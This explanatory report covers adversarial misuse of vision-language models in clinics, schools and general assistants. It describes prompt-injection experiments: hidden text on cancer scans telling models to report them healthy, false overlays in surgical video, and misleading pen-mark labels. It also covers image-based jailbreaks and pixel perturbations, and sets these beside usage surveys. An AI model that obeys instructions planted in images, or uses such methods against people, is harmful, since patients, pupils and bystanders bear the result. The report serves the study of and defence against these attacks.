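# Vision-language models in healthcare, education and general assistants: the consequences of adversarial misuse

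## What vision-language models are and how they can be misused

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A radiologist can give it a chest X-ray and ask for a draft report, a teacher can photograph a page of algebra and ask the model to mark it, and a traveller can point a phone at a sign and ask what it means. Some of these models, called agents, also act on their answers by clicking, sending messages or opening files.

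Adversarial misuse is the deliberate use or manipulation of a model to cause harm or gain an unfair advantage. With VLMs, much of this misuse depends on the way the model converts a picture into the same kind of representation as words before its language component processes them together.

### From pixels to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses the sequence of vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. To handle images, it needs a part that turns pixels into compatible vectors. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes the usual layout. A visual encoder cuts the image into small square patches and converts each patch into a vector, a connecting stage links those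 vectors to the language model, and the language model writes the text.

In Google's Gemma 3, for example, the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, arranged in a 64-by-64 grid, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Averaging neighbouring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16. The resulting 256 vectors are the visual tokens, and a last step converts them to the width the language model uses. Each token corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, but it also contains information the encoder has mixed in from the rest of the image. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how a 34-layer language model then processes the visual and text tokens as a single sequence.

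Other models vary the details of this design. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that produces more visual tokens for larger images and merges each two-by-two block of tokens into one. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes newer models that drop the separate encoder and feed image patches almost directly into the language model. Medical systems often follow the standard design. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same encoder, connector and language model for drafting radiology reports. *Analysis of Blood Report Images Using General Purpose Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses general models instead of a specialist system to analyze photographed lab results. A weakness in the common design is therefore likely to appear in systems used in clinics,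 in classrooms and on phones.

### No fixed line between content and instructions

Singh, He and Linzen (2026) state in *A failure of Imagination* that Qwen 2.5 VL treats vision features the same as the vectors for text tokens and joins the two into one sequence. Nothing in that sequence fixes which parts are images to describe and which are instructions to follow. Developers mark where the user's words begin, but these markers are also tokens, and they affect the model only because it has learned to give them weight.

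*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older database problem. In SQL injection, attackers typed database commands into ordinary web forms, and the database ran them. Engineers solved this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never run data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data together and predicts the next token from all of it. David C thinks there is a good chance that engineers will never fix prompt injection as thoroughly as they fixed SQL injection.

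Developers can train models to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" in which each instruction has a level of authority and the model should follow the higher-level one when two conflict. The first version of these rules, from 2024, already covered images. According to the passage quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the model must treat instructions inside images and attached files as information and not follow them by default. This rule describes how a model should behave, and how well a model follows it has to be measured.

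*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models would follow a command planted in each of 191 documents. Each model received the documents with questions attached, once as text and once as images of pages, and a system prompt that said to treat the document as untrusted. Qwen3-VL-8B still replaced its answer with the attacker's phrase in 78% of image trials, while Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 never did. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost never replaced its answer, but it added the attacker's marker to the end in 47% of image trials.

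Images were generally safer than text in these tests: Qwen added the marker in 74% of text trials and 5% of image trials. Failure to read the pages explains at most part of this difference. The models often transcribed the planted command correctly and identified it as a command without carrying it out, and Qwen obeyed the command on the same page more often when the user authorised it. So the missing boundary does not make every model obey every command in an image. Haiku's results suggest that training can produce strong resistance, but a hospital or school cannot assume that the model it bought has it.

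Enlarging the type from size 20 to size 32 also raised the rate at which Qwen followed the replacement command by more than 25 percentage points. The researchers controlled the type size in the experiment, but in ordinary use the pupil who photographs a worksheet or the patient who uploads a letter controls it.

### Injection, jailbreak, perturbation and plain error

In prompt injection, someone puts instructions in material that the model has to process, such as text inside an image, and the model follows them. For example, someone adds "report no abnormality" in small print to the corner of a scan, and the model drafts a report that lists none.

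A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user spells out a forbidden request in picture symbols and supplies a key, and the model decodes the request and answers it.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, someone could alter a photograph of a malignant mole so slightly that a doctor wouldn't notice the change, but the model would call the mole harmless.

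The categories overlap because "perturbation" describes the attacker's method, while "injection" and "jailbreak" describe what the attacker gets the model to do. *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) describes work by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who altered the pixels of images so that a model followed instructions without any readable text. It also reports that the filters commonly used against prompt injection check text but not pixels. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) adds another type of attack, in which the attacker corrupts the training data so that a hidden trigger works months later. This requires access to the training process or its data, which a patient, pupil or passer-by seldom has.

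Adversarial misuse differs from a model making mistakes on its own. Mehmood and colleagues describe medical models that hallucinate findings, writing clinically plausible statements about things that are not in the image. Because nobody intends these errors, the US standards institute NIST (2025) leaves them out of its catalogue of attacks. Misuse and unprompted error also need different tests. A model that fails on one ordinary image in a hundred may look very good when tested on random images, but an attacker will search for the images on which it fails.

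### Who attacks whom

In the simplest case, the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's rules. OpenAI (2025) describes how an assistant might cause harm just by following instructions, for instance by giving directions for self-harm or advice that helps with a violent act. Images offer a way around the model's refusals. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, tried four kinds of visual disguise on six leading models and concluded that safety training on text does not automatically carry over to intent expressed in an image. In healthcare, Huang and colleagues, whose work Jain and colleagues survey, broke the restrictions of medical models with attacks that included images mismatched to the question. Misuse in schools is often simpler. A student can photograph an exam question during the exam and get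 the answer without a jailbreak, because the photograph may not show that an exam is under way.

In other cases, the user is innocent and a third party manipulates what the user's model processes. *ARGUS* (2025), a paper on defences, assumes an attacker who has no inside access and knows only what an ordinary user knows. This attacker puts a doctored image on a web page and waits for someone's assistant to load it, hoping, for example, that an agent reading the screen will open a dangerous link. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) deals with instructions in the physical surroundings that a camera picks up. Fu and colleagues, also in the survey by Jain and colleagues, made images that caused a model to use tools such as a calendar when the user hadn't asked it to. In a hospital, the equivalent attacker is someone who can slip a marked image into a patient's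 record, and in a school it might be whoever designs a worksheet that pupils will photograph for help.

The user can also deceive an institution that relies on the model. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. A pupil could do the same to a model that grades homework, and a claimant to one that reads scans for an insurer. People attempt this kind of deception on a large scale when money is involved. NIST reports that ID.me, a face-recognition service that several US state agencies used to check identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. ID.me used a face matcher, not a VLM, but people have the same incentive to deceive any model that judges their pictures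 when they stand to gain from the result.

Finally, a user may use the model against a bystander. Someone might photograph a stranger and ask where they live or work, a pupil might do the same to a classmate, or a visitor to a clinic might photograph another patient's paperwork and ask the model to explain the diagnosis. Because the model may be working as designed, this kind of misuse fits poorly into catalogues such as that of Jain and colleagues, who sort attacks by what goes wrong in the model. The bystander has few means of defence. One is prompt injection, which is usually a method of attack. *Leave My Images Alone* (2026) proposes using it to stop models from analysing a person's images.

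### What each setting stands to lose

In healthcare the central danger is a missed diagnosis, and whether the harm can be undone depends mostly on how soon someone catches the error. If a manipulated report calls a tumour benign and a radiologist looks again a week later, the patient has lost a week. If nobody looks for a year, the tumour may have grown, and correcting the report will not reverse that. A false finding can also do irreversible harm if it leads to an operation. Exposure of a medical record is permanent because a patient cannot change a diagnosis the way they would change a leaked password.

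A false grade is easier to correct, because a second marker can read the script and the school can amend the result, provided that someone notices before a university gives the place to somebody else. Cheating is more serious in qualifications that license people to do dangerous work, because if it goes undetected, their future patients or clients may be harmed. Harm to a child is a different kind of problem, because no appeals procedure can undo it. A model might, for example, help a pupil towards self-harm, or help a stranger work out which school a child attends from the uniform in a photograph.

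The harm a misused general assistant can do depends on what it can access. David C puts the upper limit at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. An assistant that only describes pictures can mislead its user, while one that also reads mail and makes payments can pass on private files or spend money. A bank may reverse a payment, and a backup may restore deleted files, but nobody can recall data once a stranger has copied it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends mandatory human approval for payments, use of credentials, data exports, changes of access and destructive operations, which include several of the actions that are hardest to reverse. Such approval does not protect bystanders exposed by a text answer, such as someone who has moved away from a violent partner and has to move again because the model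 recognised their new street.

### How researchers measure attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. This definition doesn't specify what counts as one attack or who judges success. Azulay and colleagues tried each harmful request five times and counted a success if any try produced a full, usable answer. They had three AI models judge each response by vote, and two of these, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the six models under attack. By this measure, their picture cipher succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 for 40.9% of requests, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text cipher. Liu and colleagues averaged over single attempts and checked only whether the response carried out the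 planted command.

A 40% success rate means different things on these two scales, because an attack that works one time in five succeeds at least once in five independent tries about 67% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to comparing the two-year survival rate under one treatment with the three-year rate under another. Comparisons within a study, such as picture cipher against text cipher, are more reliable. Real attackers also differ in how many tries they get. When Liu and colleagues let the attacker work through up to eight prepared commands, Qwen and Gemini lost most of the protection that images had given them against added markers and altered formats, though GPT-5-nano kept its own.

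A rate therefore means little without a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. Threat models differ most in how much access the attacker has. In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, and can calculate directly which change to the input will do most damage. In a black-box attack, they can only send inputs and see the outputs. A transfer attack gets around that limit by preparing the image on a model the attacker can inspect and then using it against one they cannot. Jain and colleagues report that Dong and colleagues did this to Google's Bard in 2023, with images optimised on other vision encoders. Shared parts probably help transfer attacks, since many products build on published encoders.

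Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access and 16 white-box, with the rest in between or mixed. White-box results show the worst case, and they matter in practice because attackers can study a copy of any freely downloadable model that a hospital runs. Still, people with something to gain often use methods that require no calculation. NIST cites an examination of 4,600 web-page images that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring.

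## Surveys and usage records: who relies on these models

The harm these attacks can do depends partly on how many people rely on the models and what those people show them. Company records and surveys leave little doubt that very large numbers of people use chatbots for health questions and schoolwork. They are much weaker evidence of how often people send images, because most of the figures count typed questions and images together.

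### Patients and chatbots

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the largest figures. In January 2026, its *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about healthcare each day, and that one in four of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users do so each week. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the weekly number had passed 300 million by 23 July. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* gives the January weekly figure as 230 million, so the count rose by about 30% in six months.

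These counts come from usage records, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. But OpenAI decides what counts as a health question, and it defines the term broadly. Its July examples range from understanding a lab result to building a healthier routine. OpenAI also had something to promote each time, since it used the January report to ask regulators for a clearer path for AI medical devices and published the July figure in a product launch. The numbers are good evidence that people commonly ask ChatGPT about health, but they don't show how many people decide whether to see a doctor based on its answers.

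Polls of US adults give widely different estimates of how many use AI for health information. KFF, a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults between 24 February and 2 March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year (KFF, 2026). A Pew Research Center poll reported in Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) found that 22% had used chatbots for health information. OpenAI's own survey found that three in five US adults had used AI tools for their health in the previous three months. That is nearly twice KFF's share, even though a shorter period should give a smaller one. Wording may explain part of the gap, since "AI tools" could include the AI summaries that search engines now show to people who never asked for them. All three polls also rely on people's memory of what they did.

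The polls' results are closer when the question is about a specific task. In KFF's poll, 19% of adults had used AI to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June and found that 51% use chatbots, and that 39% of those users turn to them for help with lab results. That is about 20% of all adults, close to KFF's figure, although the questions differed and the polls were three or four months apart. A later KFF poll, from May 2026, found that 29% of adults use chatbots for health information at least monthly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*.

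KFF also came closest to measuring what people upload. Of those who had used AI for health, 41% had given a chatbot personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes. That is 13% of all adults, or roughly 35 million people. The figure doesn't show how many people uploaded images, because it would include someone who pasted in the text of a blood test and might miss someone who photographed a rash but didn't think of the photo as medical information.

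Evidence that people rely on these models to interpret photos of their bodies is mostly anecdotal. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) quotes a dentist, Andrew Elnazir, whose patients arrive already worried about expensive work because of a chatbot's assessment of a photo of their teeth. The same article mentions a Northwestern Medicine study of ten apps that analyse photos for skin cancer, none of which met the researchers' benchmarks for accuracy. These apps may use narrow image classifiers rather than VLMs, but they show that consumers can already get an automated assessment of a mole without seeing a doctor.

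Follow-up with a doctor matters a great deal for misuse, because the doctor might catch an answer that somebody had manipulated. KFF found that 58% of the people who used AI for physical health advice followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of the rest may have had questions that never needed a doctor. Others had trouble reaching one. Among AI health users, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for turning to AI, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Another 28% said they had received test results before they could discuss them with anyone.

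Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of Americans are uncomfortable with AI in tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice the share who are comfortable. OpenAI executives, whose company faces a lawsuit over ChatGPT's health advice, told reporters that they do not intend ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. Yet half of the chatbot users in Pew's June survey use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms.

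### Health in ChatGPT

Since the July launch, adults in the United States can connect Apple Health and their medical records to ChatGPT. Fierce Healthcare reports that these include records from hospitals that use Epic and Oracle Health, two electronic record systems. The model can then compare a new lab result with earlier ones, or take a recent injury into account when someone asks for weekend plans. An earlier version kept these features in a separate part of the app, but OpenAI found that more than 70% of health conversations took place outside it. With the user's permission, the model can now use the connected data in any conversation.

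By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses the records, but a user can turn these prompts off by choosing to always allow access. OpenAI has added further checks for when ChatGPT is about to disclose health information through another connected service, for example by sending a running partner a training plan based on the user's Apple Health data. OpenAI tests these checks with red teams, people who act as attackers.

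For anyone who connects their records, the worst outcome by David C's measure now includes a stranger obtaining their medical history. The figure of 300 million a week doesn't show how many people have taken on this risk, because it includes everyone who asks a health question, whether or not they have connected their records.

### Doctors and draft radiology reports

Surveys also find that many doctors use AI, mostly for work with text. The American Medical Association found that 81% of physicians use it, about double the share in 2023. Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare* describes the uses as keeping up with medical research and helping with records. The association's 2024 survey, which OpenAI quotes in its January report, found that 66% of physicians used AI for at least one purpose, but only 12% used it to help with a diagnosis, compared with 11%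 the year before. The share using it for diagnosis may well have grown since, but the overall total is a poor guide to how many doctors use a model to read images.

Patients can't fill the gap, because many don't know whether AI has been used in their care. In Pew's June survey, 16% of adults said a doctor or other provider had ever used it in their care, 37% said none had and 46% weren't sure. In the same survey, 81% of those asked thought a provider should tell them if AI is analysing their scans.

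The clinical products closest to the VLMs in this report draft radiology reports. Three companies have announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designated such a product a "breakthrough device" in 2026. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) covers the first announcement, for Cognita CXR in March. Aidoc (2026) followed on 25 June with First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) records the third announcement, in late November.

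The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and a faster review, but it does not permit the company to sell the product. To do that, the company needs an authorisation such as a 510(k) clearance, for which it must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports such a clearance in September, for a product that uses a large pretrained model to detect and mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The product does not write reports, so it is not a VLM. No VLM that drafts reports appears to have received FDA clearance by early December 2026.

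Radiology practices nevertheless seem to be using AI that drafts reports before regulators have cleared it. An article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) describes "actual deployment" of these tools, particularly in teleradiology, where radiologists read scans remotely, and in outpatient imaging. This is an impression from within the industry, and the article does not indicate how widespread the use is. It also explains that regulators find these products difficult because they are used to validating a tool on one finding at a time, such as a collapsed lung, while a full draft report might include any of thousands.

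Aidoc says that nearly 2,000 hospitals use its AI, but that number covers all of the company's products. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*, the uncleared First Read has the same underlying architecture as Aidoc's cleared tool for sorting abdominal CT scans by urgency. A weakness in the shared architecture might therefore affect a product that hospitals already use. A radiologist gives final approval to every First Read report, but how much protection that offers depends on how carefully the radiologist reads the draft.

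Hospitals can also download a medical VLM and adapt it themselves. Google released one family of such models, MedGemma, in 2025. Download counts wouldn't show how many clinics rely on it, since a student's copy and a hospital's copy count the same. Most published work on medical VLMs has yet to reach patients. Mehmood and colleagues reviewed more than 50 studies from 2020 to 2025 and classed most types of model as research benchmarks or prototypes, with "limited prospective evidence" for those that generate reports. Of the 13 studies they examined closely, only four had a human expert assess the output. The review doesn't cover the 2026 products, so it is a better guide to the research behind them than to the market.

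### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began to prescribe acne treatments in Utah with an AI system. Prices start at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients give basic health information and upload pictures of their face in different lighting. The AI analyses the pictures, maps the skin and recommends a treatment. Nolla may use a narrower image model than a VLM, but either way the prescription is based on evidence the patient supplies.

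Doctors check every recommendation for the first 100 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For roughly the next 500, they check after the system has issued the prescription, and after that the checks loosen further. Zaid Fadul, Nolla Health's chief medical adviser, says the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. The company also says it treated more than 50,000 patients in Norway in six months. Neither figure measures how well the system resists attempts to fool it.

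A patient could, for instance, send in photographs of someone else's skin to get a prescription. This would probably do little harm, because the AI handles only topical treatments and passes anything else to a clinician. A larger danger is that the AI treats another condition as acne, which could happen without any attacker.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for Nolla for twelve months but keeps some state control over the company. It states that this is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm caused by the AI's output. It must also guard against data leaks, verify the integrity of its software and information, and report to the state each month on matters such as the number of patients served and their outcomes.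 Those reports should reveal a run of bad results, but a case in which a faked photograph led to an unneeded cream would probably look ordinary.

The pilot is small and matters mostly as a precedent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the state's previous experiment, which covered routine renewals of existing prescriptions. Nolla's system makes the first prescribing decision, and it does so from pictures. Fadul hopes to extend the service to patients as young as 13 and sees promise for similar AI in radiology, where a mistake could do far more harm than a wrongly prescribed cream.

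### Pupils and teachers

Four national surveys measure the share of young Americans who use AI for schoolwork. *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (eSchool News) reports the results from RAND, a research organisation. *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork* (Angelo, 2026) reports Pew's results, and *How Teens Are Using AI* (Langreo and Baker, 2026) reports those from the non-profits Britebound and Common Sense Media.

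| Survey | Dates | Sample | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | May and December 2025 | Students aged 12 to 29; over 1,000 in December | 48% used AI for homework in May, 62% in December | eSchool News |
| Pew | 25 September to 9 October 2025 | 1,458 teenagers and their parents | 54% use AI for schoolwork | Angelo |
| Britebound | October and November 2025 | 3,000 secondary pupils aged 13 to 18 | 67% use AI for school | Langreo and Baker |
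| Common Sense Media | 30 April to 14 May 2026 | 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 | 70% use AI for schoolwork | Langreo and Baker |

The surveys in the table cover different ages and word their questions differently, so most of the differences between their figures are weak evidence that use rose from 48% to 70% in a year. The rise RAND found is better evidence, because RAND asked its youth panel the same question twice. Middle and high school pupils account for most of that increase, while use among college students stayed fairly steady. The growth is therefore mostly among minors, for whom some of the possible harms are worst.

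Students use AI for anything from a single explanation to all of their schoolwork. One teenager in ten told Pew that they use it for most or all of their schoolwork. The most common use in the Britebound survey was finding answers to homework problems (61%), while students surveyed by RAND most often named getting better explanations of assignments (38%). Some students may have underreported getting direct answers to homework, since 45% of those in the RAND survey consider it cheating. Parents' reports are no more reliable, since 64% of teenagers told Pew that they use chatbots but only 51% of parents thought their teenager did.

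Most pupils use the same assistants as everyone else. In RAND's survey, 53% used ChatGPT for school and 28% used Google's Gemini, while only 15% used homework platforms such as Chegg or Brainly. Flaws in general assistants therefore also affect the help pupils get with homework, and a school that vets its own software still has little influence over the models its pupils use at home.

None of these figures separates photographed homework from typed questions. A geometry diagram or a handwritten worksheet is much easier to photograph than to describe, so pictures probably make up a fair part of the use in mathematics and science, but this is a guess.

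The surveys also don't show how many teachers grade with AI, because they covered pupils and parents. A pupil who hides an instruction in an essay gains nothing if a person marks it, so the number of pupils who could cheat this way depends on how many teachers let a model do the marking. Only about a third of the students RAND surveyed said their school had a schoolwide policy on AI, and many said the rules differed from teacher to teacher, so a pupil may not know whether a person or a model will mark an essay.

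### General assistants, cameras and screens

The broadest record of how people use a general assistant is a 2025 study by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, summarised in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. They used automated tools to sort 1.5 million conversations by purpose, so no researcher had to read the messages. Three-quarters of the conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing, and about 70% of use was unrelated to work. People asked for information or advice in about half of the messages, and asked the model to produce something or complete a task in 40%.

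The full working paper classifies about 10% of ChatGPT messages as tutoring and about 7% as multimedia. Neither share measures image input. Multimedia includes requests to create pictures as well as questions about them, and a pupil's request for help with a photographed equation may well be counted as tutoring. The study also excludes business plans, so it doesn't cover hospitals or schools that pay for one. It is more than a year old, and ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time.

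The study has even less information on products that process a continuous view of the user's surroundings. ChatGPT and Gemini have live camera modes, which stream video from the phone while the user talks to the model. Meta sells smart glasses with an AI that answers questions about whatever the wearer is looking at. Sales of the glasses would show how many people own them, but not how often they ask the AI about a stranger or a street sign. Be My Eyes, an app for blind people and people with low vision, offers AI descriptions of photographs. It has far fewer users than ChatGPT, but manipulated images are a particular concern for them because they often can't check the description against the picture.

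Agents that operate a computer depend on images at every step. The software takes a screenshot, the model works out where to click or what to type, and the software carries out the action, repeating this cycle until the task is finished. The user types one request, such as booking a flight, and the model may process dozens of images that the user never chose, including whatever a web page displays. A usage study that sorts conversations by what the user asked for would classify all of this as flight booking, without showing the reliance on images.

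## Experiments with hidden instructions in medical images and surgical video

Several experiments have measured how a model's answer changes when a medical image contains text that contradicts the picture. Most build on one by Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*. They used images from 18 patients with easily visible cancers and diagnoses confirmed by tissue examination. The set had three images of each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy images of the gut, and microscope images of stained tissue.

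The researchers asked each model to describe the image and fill in a template. In the attacks, they added an instruction to name the organ but call it healthy. They typed the instruction into the request, wrote it in the picture next to the scan, or wrote it in another picture sent just before. The text in the pictures was conspicuous, faint (dark grey on black) or tiny. They made 594 attacks on four models between June and September 2024, and a physician checked whether each answer reported the cancer. They excluded Google's Gemini 1.5 because it refused to process radiology images.

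| Model | Cancers missed without attack | Cancers missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The study defines the attack success rate as the increase in the share of cancers missed under attack. Subtracting the baseline makes sense because GPT-4o missed 22% of cancers even without an attack. It missed 89% with one, so its attack success rate is 67 percentage points. The rate is 51 points for Reka Core and 40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Claude 3 Opus, the paper reports 33 points, slightly less than the difference between the model's two miss rates.

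But the measure also makes weak models look more resistant than they are. Reka Core missed 41% of the cancers without an attack, so its miss rate could rise by at most 59 points, and it rose by 51. GPT-4o's rose by 67 of a possible 78 points. If no attack helped a model find a cancer it would otherwise have missed, the attacks made both models miss about 86% of the cancers they would have found, even though the attack success rates are 16 points apart. Reka Core had the highest total miss rate under attack, which would matter most to a patient.

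Faint text worked about as well as conspicuous text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 33% of the cancers with faint text and 58% with conspicuous text, while Claude 3 Opus missed 14% and 69%. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% with no attack at all, so the 14% is more likely noise from dividing 18 patients into smaller groups than an effect of the text. The attacks worked on all image types, with average success rates from 32% for ultrasound and endoscopy to 61% for microscope images, but only the difference between ultrasound and CT was statistically significant.

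### Surgical video

In a video, an attacker also has to choose how long the text stays on screen. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, tested this on 100 clips of keyhole surgery and colonoscopy, most of them 30 seconds long. The models had eight tasks: spotting a sponge, a needle, a specimen bag, bleeding or a polyp, identifying the stage of an operation, grading the surgeon's skill, and judging whether a surgeon removing a gallbladder had exposed the anatomy well enough to cut safely.

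In the top right corner of the video, the researchers added a line that looked like an automatic detection system's readout and gave a false result, such as that no polyp had been found. They ran the tests in February 2026 and measured the share of correct answers.

| Model | No false text | First frame only | Last frame only | First half | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 73% | 54% | 50% |
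| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 57% | 29% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 59% | 26% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 39% | 30% | 24% |

False text in one frame of a 30-second, 750-frame clip cut the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high from 65% to 44%. Every model lost more accuracy when the text stayed on screen longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most resistant, and its answers sometimes included a warning that the overlay didn't match the video, but its accuracy still fell by 30 points when the text appeared throughout the clip.

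One weakness of the main test is that every clip in the five detection tasks contained the sponge, needle, bag, bleeding or polyp the model was asked to detect. A model that tended to answer "yes" would therefore look more accurate than it was. A follow-up test on bleeding addresses this by adding ten clips without bleeding.

The false text reduced accuracy whether or not there was bleeding. When it stated that there was no bleeding in images where bleeding was visible, accuracy fell from 100% to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 100% to 42% for Qwen 2.5-VL. When it stated that there was bleeding where there was none, accuracy fell from 90% to 67% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 70% to 3% for Qwen. If a surgical team relied on such a system, a missed bleed could delay their response to a haemorrhage, while a false alarm could send them looking for a nonexistent bleed or teach them to ignore later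 alarms.

Zhang and colleagues also tested less prominent text, disguised as ordinary equipment readings like the gas flow figures surgeons see during keyhole operations. The disguised text misled o4-mini-high as often as the standard overlay did (accuracy was 50% in both cases), but Gemini 2.5 Pro was still right 93% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before giving a verdict. The attack made these assessments less accurate too. Gemini 1.5 Pro assessed every feature correctly in the unaltered clips, but its accuracy under attack fell to between 70% and 87%, depending on the feature. For o4-mini-high, correct assessments of the amount of blood fell from 73% to 33%. The researchers conclude that the false text disrupts the model's perception and doesn't just override its final answer.

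That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The model writes the "observations" after processing the overlay, so it may be fitting them to an answer it was already likely to give. Either way, a surgeon who checked the model's reasoning would often find that it supported the false verdict. Asking for the reasoning wasn't a dependable defence either. It raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67%, lowered that of o4-mini-high from 50% to 37% and made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

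### Pen marks and false labels

The overlays in the surgical videos contained false results rather than instructions, and the models' answers often matched the overlay instead of the picture. Researchers call both prompt injection, but the difference affects the defence. OpenAI's rule that a model should treat text in images as information would stop it from following a command, but not from relying on a false label. A hospital also can't simply tell a model to ignore all text, because some of it is useful, such as a marker showing which side of the body is in the scan.

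False labels can appear on medical images without an attacker. Pathologists often write on glass slides to record a lymph node count or mark an area for further tests. In *A pen mark is all you need*, Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues found pen marks on an average of 11.6% of the 3,795 slides they examined in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public research archive. Five German pathology institutes checked their recent cases and found marks on 18.1% of slides. Two-thirds of the marked slides had readable text.

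The researchers then put handwritten-style labels on slide images and asked Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o for the stage of a tumour, the number of affected lymph nodes or the mutation in a thyroid cancer. All three models scored 0% when the label was false. When it was correct, both Claude models scored 100% and GPT-4o scored 84%. The researchers also stamped images of ovarian tissue with the logo of an invented prostate cancer centre, and images of prostate tissue with the logo of an invented ovarian cancer centre. The models identified the organ in these images correctly at most 9% of the time.

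Marks are common on real slides, but the researchers added the false labels themselves. Most real notes are presumably correct, and a model that reads them would look more accurate than it is. A hospital that tests a model on marked slides may therefore be measuring how well it reads handwriting. Patients are at risk when a note is wrong, out of date or about a different part of the slide. Clusmann and colleagues did not measure how often that happens.

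A model that can't interpret the tissue might reasonably rely on a pathologist's note, which could explain some of the results. The models averaged only 31% on the lymph node task without labels. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the right mutation in 93% of unlabelled slides and in none of those with a false label, so it could evidently get the answer from the tissue but gave the answer on the label instead.

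### Newer models and larger samples

The 594 attacks in the oncology study all used images of the same 18 patients, and the 3,888 observations in the pen-mark study came from 72 cases. Repeating a question about the same image shows how consistent a model is, but not how it would perform on other patients. The main effects, such as the rise in GPT-4o's miss rate from 22% to 89%, are too large to be chance. The exact percentages and the ranking of image types are much less certain.

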